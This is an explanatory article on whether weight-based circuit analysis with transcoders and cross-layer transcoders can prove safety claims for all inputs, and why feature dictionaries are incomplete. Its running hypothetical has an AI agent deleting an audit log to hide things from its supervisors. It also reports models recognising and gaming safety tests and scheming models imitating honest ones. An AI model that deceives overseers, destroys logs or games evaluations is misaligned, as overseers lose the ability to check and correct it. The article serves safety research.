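# Can input-invariant circuit analysis support safety claims that hold for all inputs?

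## What is an input-invariant circuit in a language model?

A *circuit* is a set of components inside a neural network whose interactions account for some behaviour of the network. Most circuits published in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, describe how a language model handles one prompt or a narrow family of prompts. An *input-invariant* circuit consists of connections that can be computed from the model's weights (its trained parameters), so they stay the same whatever text the model is processing.

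*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gave a method for computing connections that are the same on every input, through the part of a language model where this had been hardest. These connections matter for AI safety because they might support claims about prompts nobody has tried, whereas a test on examples gives evidence about inputs like those examples. Whether they can support such claims is unsettled, and the doubt extends to interpretability as a whole. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, calls it unclear whether current methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural testing misses.

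### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used in their case studies, has a vocabulary of a little over 50,000 tokens. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and each layer in turn adds to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum of the embedding and the layers' additions the *residual stream*. A last matrix converts the final vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token that might come next.

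Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, using several *attention heads* in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then brings over a transformed copy of the vectors there. Elhage and colleagues call these separate computations the QK circuit, which sets the weights, and the OV circuit, which transforms the vectors.

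The other part, the *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. The outputs of the non-linear function are the activations of *neurons*. This function makes the layer hard to analyse because a neuron that is inactive on one prompt may be active on another, so no single matrix describes how the layer turns input into output.

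Because the residual stream is purely additive, the product of one layer's output matrix and a much later layer's input matrix gives the strength of the direct connection between them. Elhage and colleagues named these products *virtual weights*.

A virtual weight is only informative if the units it connects have a clear meaning, and single neurons often do not. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they are active on several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so their representations overlap. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have a hundred times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Interpretability researchers therefore work with *features*, which are directions or units that a sparse method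 extracts from the model. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a meaning people can name.

### What one prompt leaves open

In 2024, the standard way to extract features was the sparse autoencoder, a wide network trained to reconstruct the activations at one place in a model from a small number of feature vectors. Training one autoencoder on an MLP layer's inputs and another on its outputs gives two lists of features, but it doesn't show how the layer computes the output features from the input features. To find out, a researcher can *patch* an input feature, which means changing it on a given prompt, running the rest of the model, and checking whether the output feature changes.

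Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the weakness of patching with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt shows that this feature matters for some later feature. It doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would have the same effect on another prompt, or whether the later feature stays inactive on some prompts where the Polish-surname feature is active. Gradient-based methods, which measure how fast the later feature changes as the earlier one does, have the same weakness, because the gradient passes through the MLP's neurons and so depends on which of them the prompt activates. Averaging over many prompts gives the connection's typical strength but doesn't show what it does on any single prompt.

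### Transcoders, and the split into two factors

A *transcoder* gets around the neurons by replacing them. It is a wide, sparse network that researchers train to imitate the input-output behaviour of one MLP layer. For an input vector x, it computes

> feature activations: z(x) = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)
>
> output: TC(x) = W_dec · z(x) + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Every feature has two vectors of its own. Its *encoder* vector, a row of W_enc, determines how active the feature is on a given input. Its *decoder* vector, a column of W_dec, is what the feature adds to the residual stream, scaled by that activation. Training minimises

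> ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term penalizes any difference from the real layer's output. The second penalizes total activation, which pushes most features to zero on most inputs, and λ sets the balance between the two. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 features per dimension of the residual stream, or 24,576 for a layer of GPT-2 small. The features were about as interpretable as those of autoencoders. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from a larger model, the researchers could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

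The factorisation takes a few lines. Put a transcoder at each MLP layer and ask what makes a feature in a late layer active on some token. Before the ReLU, its activation is its encoder vector e multiplied, as a dot product, by the residual stream at that point, plus a constant. The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of all earlier components, and the dot product of e with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products. One of the terms is e · MLP(x), for an earlier MLP layer. Replace that layer's output with its transcoder's output, which is a sum of decoder vectors d scaled by activations z, and the term breaks up by feature:

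> contribution of the earlier feature = z(x) × (d · e)

The activation z(x) depends on the prompt, but the dot product d · e, the virtual weight between the two features, is fixed once training ends.

The derivation is approximate. The transcoder does not reproduce the MLP's output exactly, and the formula omits the part it misses, called the *error term*. The model also normalises the residual stream before each MLP layer by dividing it by a number that depends on its overall size. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this as multiplication by a constant that they estimate from the model's activations. For contributions that travel through an attention head from another position, they multiply the encoder vector by the head's OV matrix and take the head's attention pattern on the prompt as given.

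A toy example with invented numbers shows how the two factors work. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions. A Polish-surname feature in layer 3 has the decoder vector (1, 2, 0), and an English-surname feature, also in layer 3, has (2, 1, 0). A feature in layer 6 has the encoder vector (0.5, 1, −1) and the constant −3. The virtual weight from the Polish-surname feature to the layer 6 feature is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2.5. The virtual weight from the English-surname feature is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2. We then run three prompts.

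| Prompt contains | Polish-surname activation | Contribution (× 2.5) | English-surname activation | Contribution (× 2) | Sum, minus 3 | Layer-6 feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a clear Polish surname | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | active at 2 |
| a doubtful Polish surname | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | silent |
| an English surname | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | active at 1 |

Patching only the prompt with the clear Polish surname would correctly show that Polish surnames matter, but it would miss what the other two rows show. Reading the weights reveals both connections without running the model, and is enough to work out that the Polish-surname feature's activation must exceed 1.2 to switch on the layer-6 feature by itself. The weights don't show how active either surname feature becomes on real text, because that depends on the prompt.

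Because ReLU activations are never negative, the sign of the virtual weight determines the direction of one feature's direct effect on another for every input. A negative weight means the first feature can only push the second down directly, and a weight of zero means it has no direct effect. In either case, the first feature may still affect the second through attention heads or intermediate features.

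"Invariant" here means the same for every input, not for every transcoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single MLP neurons. In the late layers of the models studied, these features account for roughly half or more of all feature activations, and they tend to reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. The remaining features vary much more between runs. In a series of transcoders of growing size, about 9,800 of 32,000 features had a strong match in a second run, compared with about 22,000 of a million. Most virtual weights in a large transcoder therefore connect features that another run would have learned differently, which makes it hard to treat those weights as facts about the underlying model.

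### Reading features without seeing the text

The same dot product can be taken between a feature's encoder vector and the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This gives a list of how strongly each token directly drives the feature, computed without any prompt, which Dunefsky and colleagues call the feature's *de-embedding*. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, endings of mostly Polish and other European surnames.

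To test how much they could learn from such information, they ran nine blind case studies. In each, they picked a random feature from the transcoder for the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers and tried to work out what it responds to without reading any text that activated it. They could use the weights freely and compute activations on prompts identified only by number.

To interpret feature 355, the researchers took a prompt on which it was strongly active at the 37th token and traced which earlier features contributed. They used de-embeddings to identify what those features respond to. The contributing features responded to semicolons at token 37 and to years such as 1973 and 1967 at token 36. At token 35, one feature's strongest fixed connections led back to a first-layer feature for endings like *kowski* and another for names like *Burnett* and *Hawkins*, so the researchers took it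 for a surname feature. Token 31 looked like an opening parenthesis. Before reading the text, they guessed that feature 355 is active on semicolons inside academic citations. The prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the feature's other top examples also fit the guess.

The researchers judged that five of their nine studies succeeded, two mostly succeeded and two failed. In seven of the nine, they followed a stricter rule against looking at which first-layer features were active on the prompt, since these often reveal the tokens. These results are good evidence that the weights carry readable information, but weaker evidence that the weights are enough on their own, because even under the stricter rule the researchers used activations on chosen prompts to decide which connections to follow.

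They concluded that one feature responds to biology as a subject of study, but it also responds to chemistry, psychology and economics. Descriptions like this, which are correct but too narrow, are a problem for anyone trying to list every input that could trigger a feature. In another study they predicted that a feature would respond to past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but it is active only on "caught", and mainly on the participle. In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of all the earlier MLP layers, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, so the transcoders made the feature much less selective for the participle.

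The longest of Dunefsky and colleagues' studies concerned a known circuit. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings greater than 37. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced this behaviour to MLP layer 10, a late layer, and analysed its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of this form and picked the layer-10 transcoder features whose activations varied most. They then computed the fixed connections to these features from the first layer's transcoder through one attention head in layer 9. The strongest connections came from features with two-digit numbers near the top of their de-embeddings. This is unlikely to be chance, since the vocabulary has over 50,000 tokens and only 100 are two-digit numbers. The results suggested that a few features each respond to years in a certain range and raise the scores of the years after that range.

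To check it, they switched off all but the top features, or all but the top neurons, and measured how well the model still did the task. When they kept 23 or fewer, transcoder features did better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, because it raised every year's score about equally. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original layer. As in the blind studies, they used prompts to decide where to look and the weights to explain what they found there.

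*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has since automated part of this reading. Its WeightLens method keeps only the connections that are statistical outliers, collects the tokens they point to, and then runs the model to discard tokens that fail to activate the feature. For features that respond to particular tokens, the resulting descriptions match or beat those from methods that need a large dataset and a second language model to explain the features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that the weights alone can mislead for features that depend on context.

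### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder of the 2024 kind covers one layer, but models often repeat similar computations across layers. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *cross-layer transcoder*, or CLT, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. CLTs were trained with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, and the reconstruction of each MLP layer's output is the sum of contributions from features at that layer and earlier ones. The training loss again adds reconstruction error, now over all layers, to a penalty on feature activity. Replacing the model's MLP layers with the CLT gives a *replacement model*. The largest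 one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts, with an average of 88 features active per token.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) give shorter explanations than single-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the CLT had them only in the first layer.

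With a CLT, the virtual weight is the dot product of the later feature's encoder with the *sum* of the earlier feature's decoders for every layer before the later feature's. If the Polish-surname feature in the toy example comes from a CLT and has decoder vectors (1, 2, 0) for layer 3, (0, 1, 1) for layer 4 and (1, 0, 0) for layer 5, these sum to (2, 3, 1), and the dot product with (0.5, 1, −1) is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. The feature's decoders for layer 6 and above do not count, because the layer-6 feature takes its input before they add anything.

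Training a CLT takes a lot of computing resources, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that the amount grows with the number of features and layers. Researchers therefore still use single-layer transcoders, as in the Qwen-3 circuits reported in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a training rule that allocates active features across a CLT's layers instead of layer by layer. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), researchers apply CLTs to vision models and read circuits of visual concepts from the CLT's fixed weights.

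### One prompt or every prompt

Most of Ameisen and colleagues' paper is instead about the *attribution graph*, a map of which features influenced which others on a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs, and the reconstruction errors. The weight of an edge between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by the total strength of the linear paths from it to the second. These paths include the direct one through the residual stream and those through attention heads, whose patterns are frozen at their values for the prompt. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has edges from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the corresponding initials, and from those to features that promote "DAG".

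Every such edge in the graph contains a virtual weight, which is the fixed part of the direct path between two features. The graph shows only the features that were active on a particular prompt, with the strengths they had on that prompt. Without the prompt, all the connections remain, including a great many that never matter in practice because the two features are never active together.

Addition gives the clearest comparison. On "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The virtual weights into features that promote numbers ending in 5 show the 6 + 9 feature as a source, along with features for other pairs, such as 7 + 8, that the model does not use for "36+59=". To make the weights this readable, Ameisen and colleagues first limited them to features active on at least 10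 of the 10,000 prompts that add two numbers below 100.

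## What would a safety claim for all inputs say, and would a full list of features support it?

Virtual weights stay the same on every prompt, so they might support safety claims about every prompt. To be usable, such a claim has to name a feature, an action and a range of inputs; "the model is safe" is too vague.

Suppose a company runs a language model as an agent on its servers, and the agent can issue a command that deletes an audit log. A transcoder trained on the model has a feature, d, that is active on text about hiding things from a supervisor. The company wants to know whether d can make the agent delete the log.

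An input x is all the text in the model's context when it chooses its next token, including text it has written itself. We can measure the influence of d on the model's output for x by running the model on x twice, once normally and once with d held at zero and everything after it allowed to change in response. E(d, x) is the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the agent issues the delete command in the normal run, minus the log-odds in the run with d at zero. If E(d, x) is positive, d pushes towards deletion.

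### Four claims, from strongest to weakest

Write F for the set of all the model's features, D for the deception-related ones, and X for the set of all possible inputs.

| Claim | With its quantifier | For the audit log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absence | For every f in F: f is not in D | The model has no deception-related feature |
| No path | For every d in D and every x in X: E(d, x) = 0 | Such features exist, but none has a route to the delete command |
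| Bounded influence | For every d in D and every x in X: E(d, x) ≤ ε | They can push towards deletion, but never by more than ε |
| On-distribution | For x drawn from a stated distribution P: the probability that E(d, x) > ε for some d in D is at most δ | On a stated kind of input, they rarely push by more than ε |

Each claim implies the ones below it. The absence claim is about features and doesn't need to refer to inputs, because a feature that doesn't exist can't be active on any input. The no-path and bounded-influence claims cover both features and inputs. Only the on-distribution claim replaces "every input" with a probability.

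The absence claim is almost certainly false for any model trained on a wide range of text. People often write about lying, and a model has to represent lying to predict that text. The features Anthropic extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it released in 2024, included ones for secrecy, for biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and for sudden betrayal. A model without any such feature would probably also fail to detect when somebody was lying to it.

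The usefulness of the bounded-influence claim depends on how likely the agent would be to delete the log without d. If ε is 2, d can multiply the odds of deletion by at most e², or about 7.4. That could raise the probability of deletion from one in a million to about seven in a million, or from 10% to about 45%. So a useful bound on d also needs a limit on how likely the action would be without d.

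None of the four claims amounts to "the agent never deletes the log to hide something", because the agent might do that through a part of the model that isn't in D. Getting from a claim about deception-related features to one about deceptive behaviour requires a further premise, that every deceptive deletion runs through a feature in D. I'll call this the completeness premise.

### What testing gives

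Behavioural testing leaves d alone and simply watches what the agent does. Suppose testers run it on n inputs, drawn independently from the distribution it will meet in use, and it never deletes the log deceptively. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

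After a million clean tests, the bound is three failures per million uses, which still allows about 3,000 deletions over a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests, more than the number of uses. The true rate may be zero, but a million clean tests can't distinguish zero from one in ten million.

The same arithmetic applies if the testers measure E(d, x) instead of behaviour. If they fix a limit ε in advance and E(d, x) stays below it on all n inputs, they can make the on-distribution claim with δ = 3/n.

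The bound depends on the tests being independent. Ten thousand rewordings of a hundred prompts give much weaker evidence than ten thousand separate prompts. The bound also depends on the mix of inputs staying the same. Suppose the agent deletes the log whenever it meets a certain kind of request, which makes up one in ten million of the inputs the tests are drawn from. A million tests will miss it about 90% of the time. If customers' habits then change and the request becomes one in a thousand, a billion uses will produce a million deletions, not 3,000.

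The bound doesn't hold against an adversary, who doesn't draw inputs at random. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If one of them triggers the deletion, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but whoever planted the trigger can type it in.

The model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. According to *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on a test for misaligned behaviour, but 8% after researchers subtracted a vector linked to evaluation awareness from its activations. This suggests that the clean result came partly from the model recognising the test. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that anyone who relies on alignment evaluations has to trust that models cannot game them. Smith and Chughtai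 (2025) report a common argument that only interpretability can help here, since a capable enough scheming model would behave almost exactly like an honest one. They add that many of the difficulties they find with looking inside a model also affect other methods, such as asking it follow-up questions.

Tests are much better at refuting a claim about all inputs than at supporting one. A single prompt on which d drives the deletion disproves the no-path claim.

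### The hope of listing every feature

Trying to get past this limit by listing a model's features is called *enumerative safety*. The idea grew out of Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition in small networks, where the aim was to quantify over features, and through them over circuits. The researchers already expected the absence claim to fail, since a model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour. They hoped to show something closer to the no-path claim, that no deception-related feature takes part in certain circuits. A complete list would also help with dangers nobody had thought to look for, because the features involved would be on it.

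In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's long-term goals, Olah (2023) wanted to be able to make claims like "a model will never lie". He pointed out that such claims concern the worst case, including inputs unlike the training data, whereas machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution. He thought the problem might be slightly easier if only deliberate failures count, though he didn't know how to define "deliberate". He proposed that a complete set of features would give researchers something to enumerate over, and so a way to reach all of the model's behaviour "in some sense". He called the idea vague and highly speculative and said it had a significant chance of not working.

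*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) addresses a narrower problem, the set of internal states a network can be in, which grows exponentially with the network's size. A layer of 512 neurons that could only be on or off would have about 10¹⁵⁴ states. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to search or enumerate such a space unless it splits into independent parts that people can understand one at a time. They trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP layer and got sets of features, called *dictionaries*, with between 512 and 131,072 entries. They wrote that a good dictionary could be used to monitor a network for a particular feature and to change its behaviour in predictable ways, among other uses, but they did not offer a safety guarantee.

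They also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, to try to remove superposition. Without superposition, a model's neurons would be its features, and listing them would be easy. They reported that the neurons in these models still responded to unrelated things.

Training can favor a neuron with two meanings over a neuron with one. Suppose four situations are equally likely, each is followed by a different token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only in the first situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in the first two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because a neuron can have more than one meaning, the list of features has to come from a dictionary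 fitted after training, along with any errors the fitting introduces.

### What dictionaries miss

Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's output with the output of their main dictionary of 4,096 features, which recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. Their largest dictionary, trained with a weaker sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5%. They warned against taking these percentages at face value because they expected each further percent to take many more features than the last.

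Dictionaries for larger models miss some concepts that the models can recall. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but a dictionary with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends mostly on how often it appears in the training text. As a rough rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. A combination of features may still represent a missing concept. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and one for New York State together pick out New York City. But New York City then has no entry of its own, and somebody reading the list has to think of the combination.

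A feature dictionary is least complete for rare concepts, which is a problem for a safety claim because the inputs that testing misses are also rare. The text used to train the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet contained no conversations in the format people use to talk to the model, so even a list of 34 million features could lack the one that matters in a particular chat. The list also leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

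The list is also very long, with about 12 million of those 34 million features in use. At a minute each, reading them would take one person a hundred years of full-time work. Language models can write the descriptions instead, but Olah worried that if one AI system audits another, interpretability may come to fail in the same cases as other safety methods. He hoped that features would fall into organised families, so that people could understand the list the way they understand a large database.

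### Splitting and absorption

A list of features can be complete only if there is a fixed set of features to list. Bricken and colleagues found that the features change with the size of the dictionary. Their dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode into ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more, a pattern called *feature splitting*. Another dictionary had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

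Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small dictionary might summarize a larger one, so getting the number of features exactly right would matter less than it seems. They also allowed that the "correct number of features" might not be a meaningful idea. A summary may be good enough for describing a model, but it is a problem for a claim about every feature, because a feature that looks harmless in the small dictionary may split into several in the larger one, and one of those may not be harmless.

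*Feature absorption* is worse for the company with the audit log, because it leaves gaps inside a feature that looks whole. The sparsity penalty causes it. Suppose the model has one direction for deception in general, (1, 0), and another for deceiving an auditor, (0, 1). The second is present only when the first is, so a case of deceiving an auditor is the vector (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each direction represents this case with two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2. A dictionary could instead have a feature that points along (1, 1). With decoder vectors of length 1, this feature represents the case by itself, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favours the second dictionary.

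In that second dictionary, the general deception feature is active on every kind of deception except deceiving an auditor. Its top examples would all look right, so anyone who read them would label it "deception". A check might find no connection between it and the delete command, even though the special feature for deceiving an auditor, perhaps labeled "audits", has a strong one.

### What a label shows

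Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text on which it is most active. The text that most activates the biding-time feature of Claude 3 Sonnet includes film dialogue about waiting for the right moment to take revenge. A model processing a spy novel, or helping someone write one, would presumably activate features like this while being honest with its user. A label based on text therefore shows only that the model represents the concept of lying, not that it can lie or is lying.

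When researchers held the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed activation, the model planned in its private notes to lie to the user. This shows that the feature can influence deceptive behaviour, but it doesn't disprove the no-path claim. That claim is about inputs, and there may be no input that activates the feature that strongly.

A feature's label also describes its weak activations less well than its strong ones, as Bricken and colleagues found. This matters little for explaining typical behaviour, since strong activations have the most effect. But a claim for all inputs has to cover those on which several features are weakly active at once.

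Searching for a particular feature can also appear to find one that the model hasn't computed. Olah gives an example from image models. Just before the layer where a model detects dog heads, it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A classifier trained on that earlier layer will find a "dog head detector", although the model has not yet computed one. A search for "the deception direction" could likewise pick up whatever tends to accompany deception in the examples.

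Sometimes the feature that controls a deceptive answer has a label that doesn't mention deception, so searching the dictionary for "lying" would miss it. When a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had, which was impossible because the word was still in the text it was reading. Researchers found a feature for inner conflict active just before the reply. When they held that feature at twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it.

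### Danger from harmless parts

The agent could delete the audit log without using any feature for deception. Suppose one feature makes the agent tidy up files it no longer needs, another makes it finish tasks quickly, and a third steers it away from text that led to penalties in training. If the log records a mistake the agent made, all three may push it towards deleting the log. Each feature is accurately labeled and harmless on its own. A reader of the list would have to consider combinations of features, and 12 million features make about 70 trillion pairs.

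Features can also combine through the text the model writes. Bricken and colleagues describe groups of features that act like a simple machine with several states. In variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature activates on the capitalised words and makes an underscore more likely, and a second activates on the underscore and makes another capitalised word more likely. The two features need no connection inside the network, because the first makes the model more likely to write the token that activates the second. Bricken and colleagues add that a model trained by reinforcement learning might learn to use such loops, since training would shape the steps together.

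So d could satisfy the no-path claim and still be responsible for the log's deletion. It might lead the agent to write, early on, "the log is no longer needed". Fifty steps later, the agent reads that sentence and deletes the log. By then d is inactive, and E(d, x) is zero on that step's input. A claim about single choices must therefore be paired with one about everything the feature can lead the model to write.

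### The strong feature hypothesis

Enumerative safety needs the completeness premise, which rests on the assumption that everything a model represents is a direction in its activations, and that each direction has one meaning that a person could state. Sceptics in the field call this assumption the *strong feature hypothesis*. There is now a good deal of evidence for the weak version, which is that many things are represented this way.

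One argument against the strong version is that a system can follow a rule that it doesn't represent anywhere. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, as the physics requires, though very few cyclists could write down the physics. A chess program may prefer a move because it has searched thousands of positions, in which case no single part of it contains the reason. If a model deceives through many habits that add up to deception, a full list of its features won't include one for deception.

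A second argument is that some features exist but mean nothing in isolation. For example, a network might count how many steps of an internal procedure it has run. The count would affect the result without corresponding to anything in the text, so nobody could label it by reading the text that activates it. A larger dictionary doesn't help. At the extreme, it would have one entry for each piece of text in the training set, which would copy the data without explaining the model.

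Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* raises an objection that would hold even if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructed everything and every feature description were exact. Its test is whether someone else could build a working copy of the model's activations from the list of features. They could not, because the list leaves out where each feature's vector points, and the positions carry information. For example, the vectors for the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order. The list could include the whole decoder matrix, but that is a table of numbers nobody understands, much like the original weights. The paper leaves open whether the theory of superposition needs an addition or a replacement. An SAE could work fairly well even if its features aren't what the model computes with, because clusters would appear in any space that places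 similar sentences close together.

Bricken and colleagues found that features recur across models. Between two one-layer transformers trained from different random starts, the typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Suppressing or activating a feature usually changed the output as its description predicted. These results are hard to explain if features are an accident of the fitting method. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results for large transcoders are much less encouraging, because most features have no strong match in a second run.

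A more practical reply is that interpretability can be useful without being complete. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* made this argument, citing evidence that models evaluate whether a statement is true separately from deciding whether to lie about it. If so, one could sometimes catch a model saying something it doesn't believe. The commenter granted that this might not hold for every kind of deception.

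I think this reply is right about finding examples of deception but doesn't help with ruling it out. A detector built from known lies is limited by those lies, just as testing is limited by its inputs. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies that open-source models had told. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to spot lying, and larger prompted models often did better. The detectors were not lists of features, so the result is only indirect evidence about dictionaries, but it shows that success on known lies can carry over poorly to new ones.

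The strong feature hypothesis matters less if the company asks only about d. To show that d cannot trigger the delete command, the company would not need to find every deceptive feature in the model, but it would need to account for everything d can act through to reach the command, starting with the virtual weights.

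## How would one show from the weights that a dangerous pathway cannot fire?

The company with the audit log wants to show that the deception feature, d, can never make the agent delete the log. To show this from the weights, it would trace every connection leading from d and show that the signal reaching the delete command is always too weak to trigger it.

The argument is easiest to follow in an idealised replacement model, where the transcoders have a feature for everything the original model represents, reproduce each MLP layer exactly, and compute its output by the same steps as the original. Attention patterns are the same for every input. No real model is like this, but an argument that fails here will also fail for a real one.

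Let c be a feature in a late layer that raises the logit of the delete command. The company has to find out when c fires and what d contributes.

### The firing condition

A feature's *pre-activation* is the total input it receives before any threshold applies. For a feature t and an input x, it is

> h_t(x) = b_t + Σ_s V_st × z_s(x)

where b_t is a constant (the bias), V_st is the virtual weight from an earlier feature s to t, and z_s(x) is the activation of s. The sum runs over all earlier features, and token embeddings count as features with an activation of 1. Because attention is fixed, V_st can also include whatever travels from s to t through attention heads. The feature's activation is then

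> z_t(x) = h_t(x) if h_t(x) > θ_t, and 0 otherwise

where θ_t is the feature's threshold. This function is called JumpReLU, and Ameisen and colleagues used it for their CLTs. Below the threshold nothing passes, and above it the whole pre-activation does. Training fixes b, V and θ, so only the activations vary with the input. Feature t can never fire if h_t(x) stays at or below θ_t for every x.

Some transcoders have no fixed threshold. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses Top-k transcoders, which keep the k features with the highest pre-activations on each input and set the rest to zero. The product of activation and virtual weight still describes what one feature adds to another, but the sum gives the later feature's activation only if that feature is among the k. Even with no connection to c, d could therefore make c active by lowering the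 pre-activation of a feature that would otherwise take c's place in the top k. The rest of the argument assumes fixed thresholds.

### Why a zero direct weight is not enough

Suppose the virtual weight from d to c is exactly zero, so that d can act on c only through other features. Let m be a feature in a layer between them, with these invented values:

- The weight from d to m is 0.6, and m has a threshold of 1.
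- The weight from m to c is 0.5, and c has a threshold of 2.
- All biases are zero, and no other feature is active.

| Activation of d | Pre-activation of m | Activation of m | Pre-activation of c | Feature c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | silent |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | silent |
| 8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | active at 2.4 |

Testers who had only seen d at 5 or below would conclude that d never activates c, which is true for the inputs they saw. But the weights show that c fires once d exceeds 2 / (0.6 × 0.5), or about 6.7.

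The same virtual weights can also support different claims depending on the transcoder's activation function. A plain ReLU with a bias of −1 would switch m on at the same point but pass on only the excess over 1. With d at 8, m's activation would be 3.8, so c would receive 1.9 and would not fire.

An indirect path can also activate c by suppressing a feature that inhibits it. Suppose some other feature always gives c an input of 3, and a caution feature, active at 4, has a weight of −0.5 to c. The pre-activation of c is 3 − 2 = 1, so c is silent. Now suppose d has a weight of −0.8 to the caution feature. With d at 5, the caution feature's pre-activation falls from 4 to 0, which switches it off, and c fires at 3 even though d has no positive weight to anything. Ameisen and colleagues found such a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people or things suppress "can't answer"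 features. A search for dangerous pathways must therefore include every path with an even number of negative weights, as well as those with none.

Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for their 18-layer model has 10 million features in 17 layers. If the features are spread evenly, about 36 trillion paths lead from one feature in the first layer to one in the last through exactly two others. An analyst can avoid listing these paths by going through the layers in order and working out the highest value each feature could reach given the highest values before it, as bound propagation does in formal verification. But this requires a limit on every activation, starting with d.

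Experiments on the model are of limited help with direct links. Researchers can change d and measure the effect on m, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, this experiment is almost certain to confirm the direct effect, because fixed weights determine it. The experiment instead tests whether the change in m carries on to c.

### A ceiling on activation

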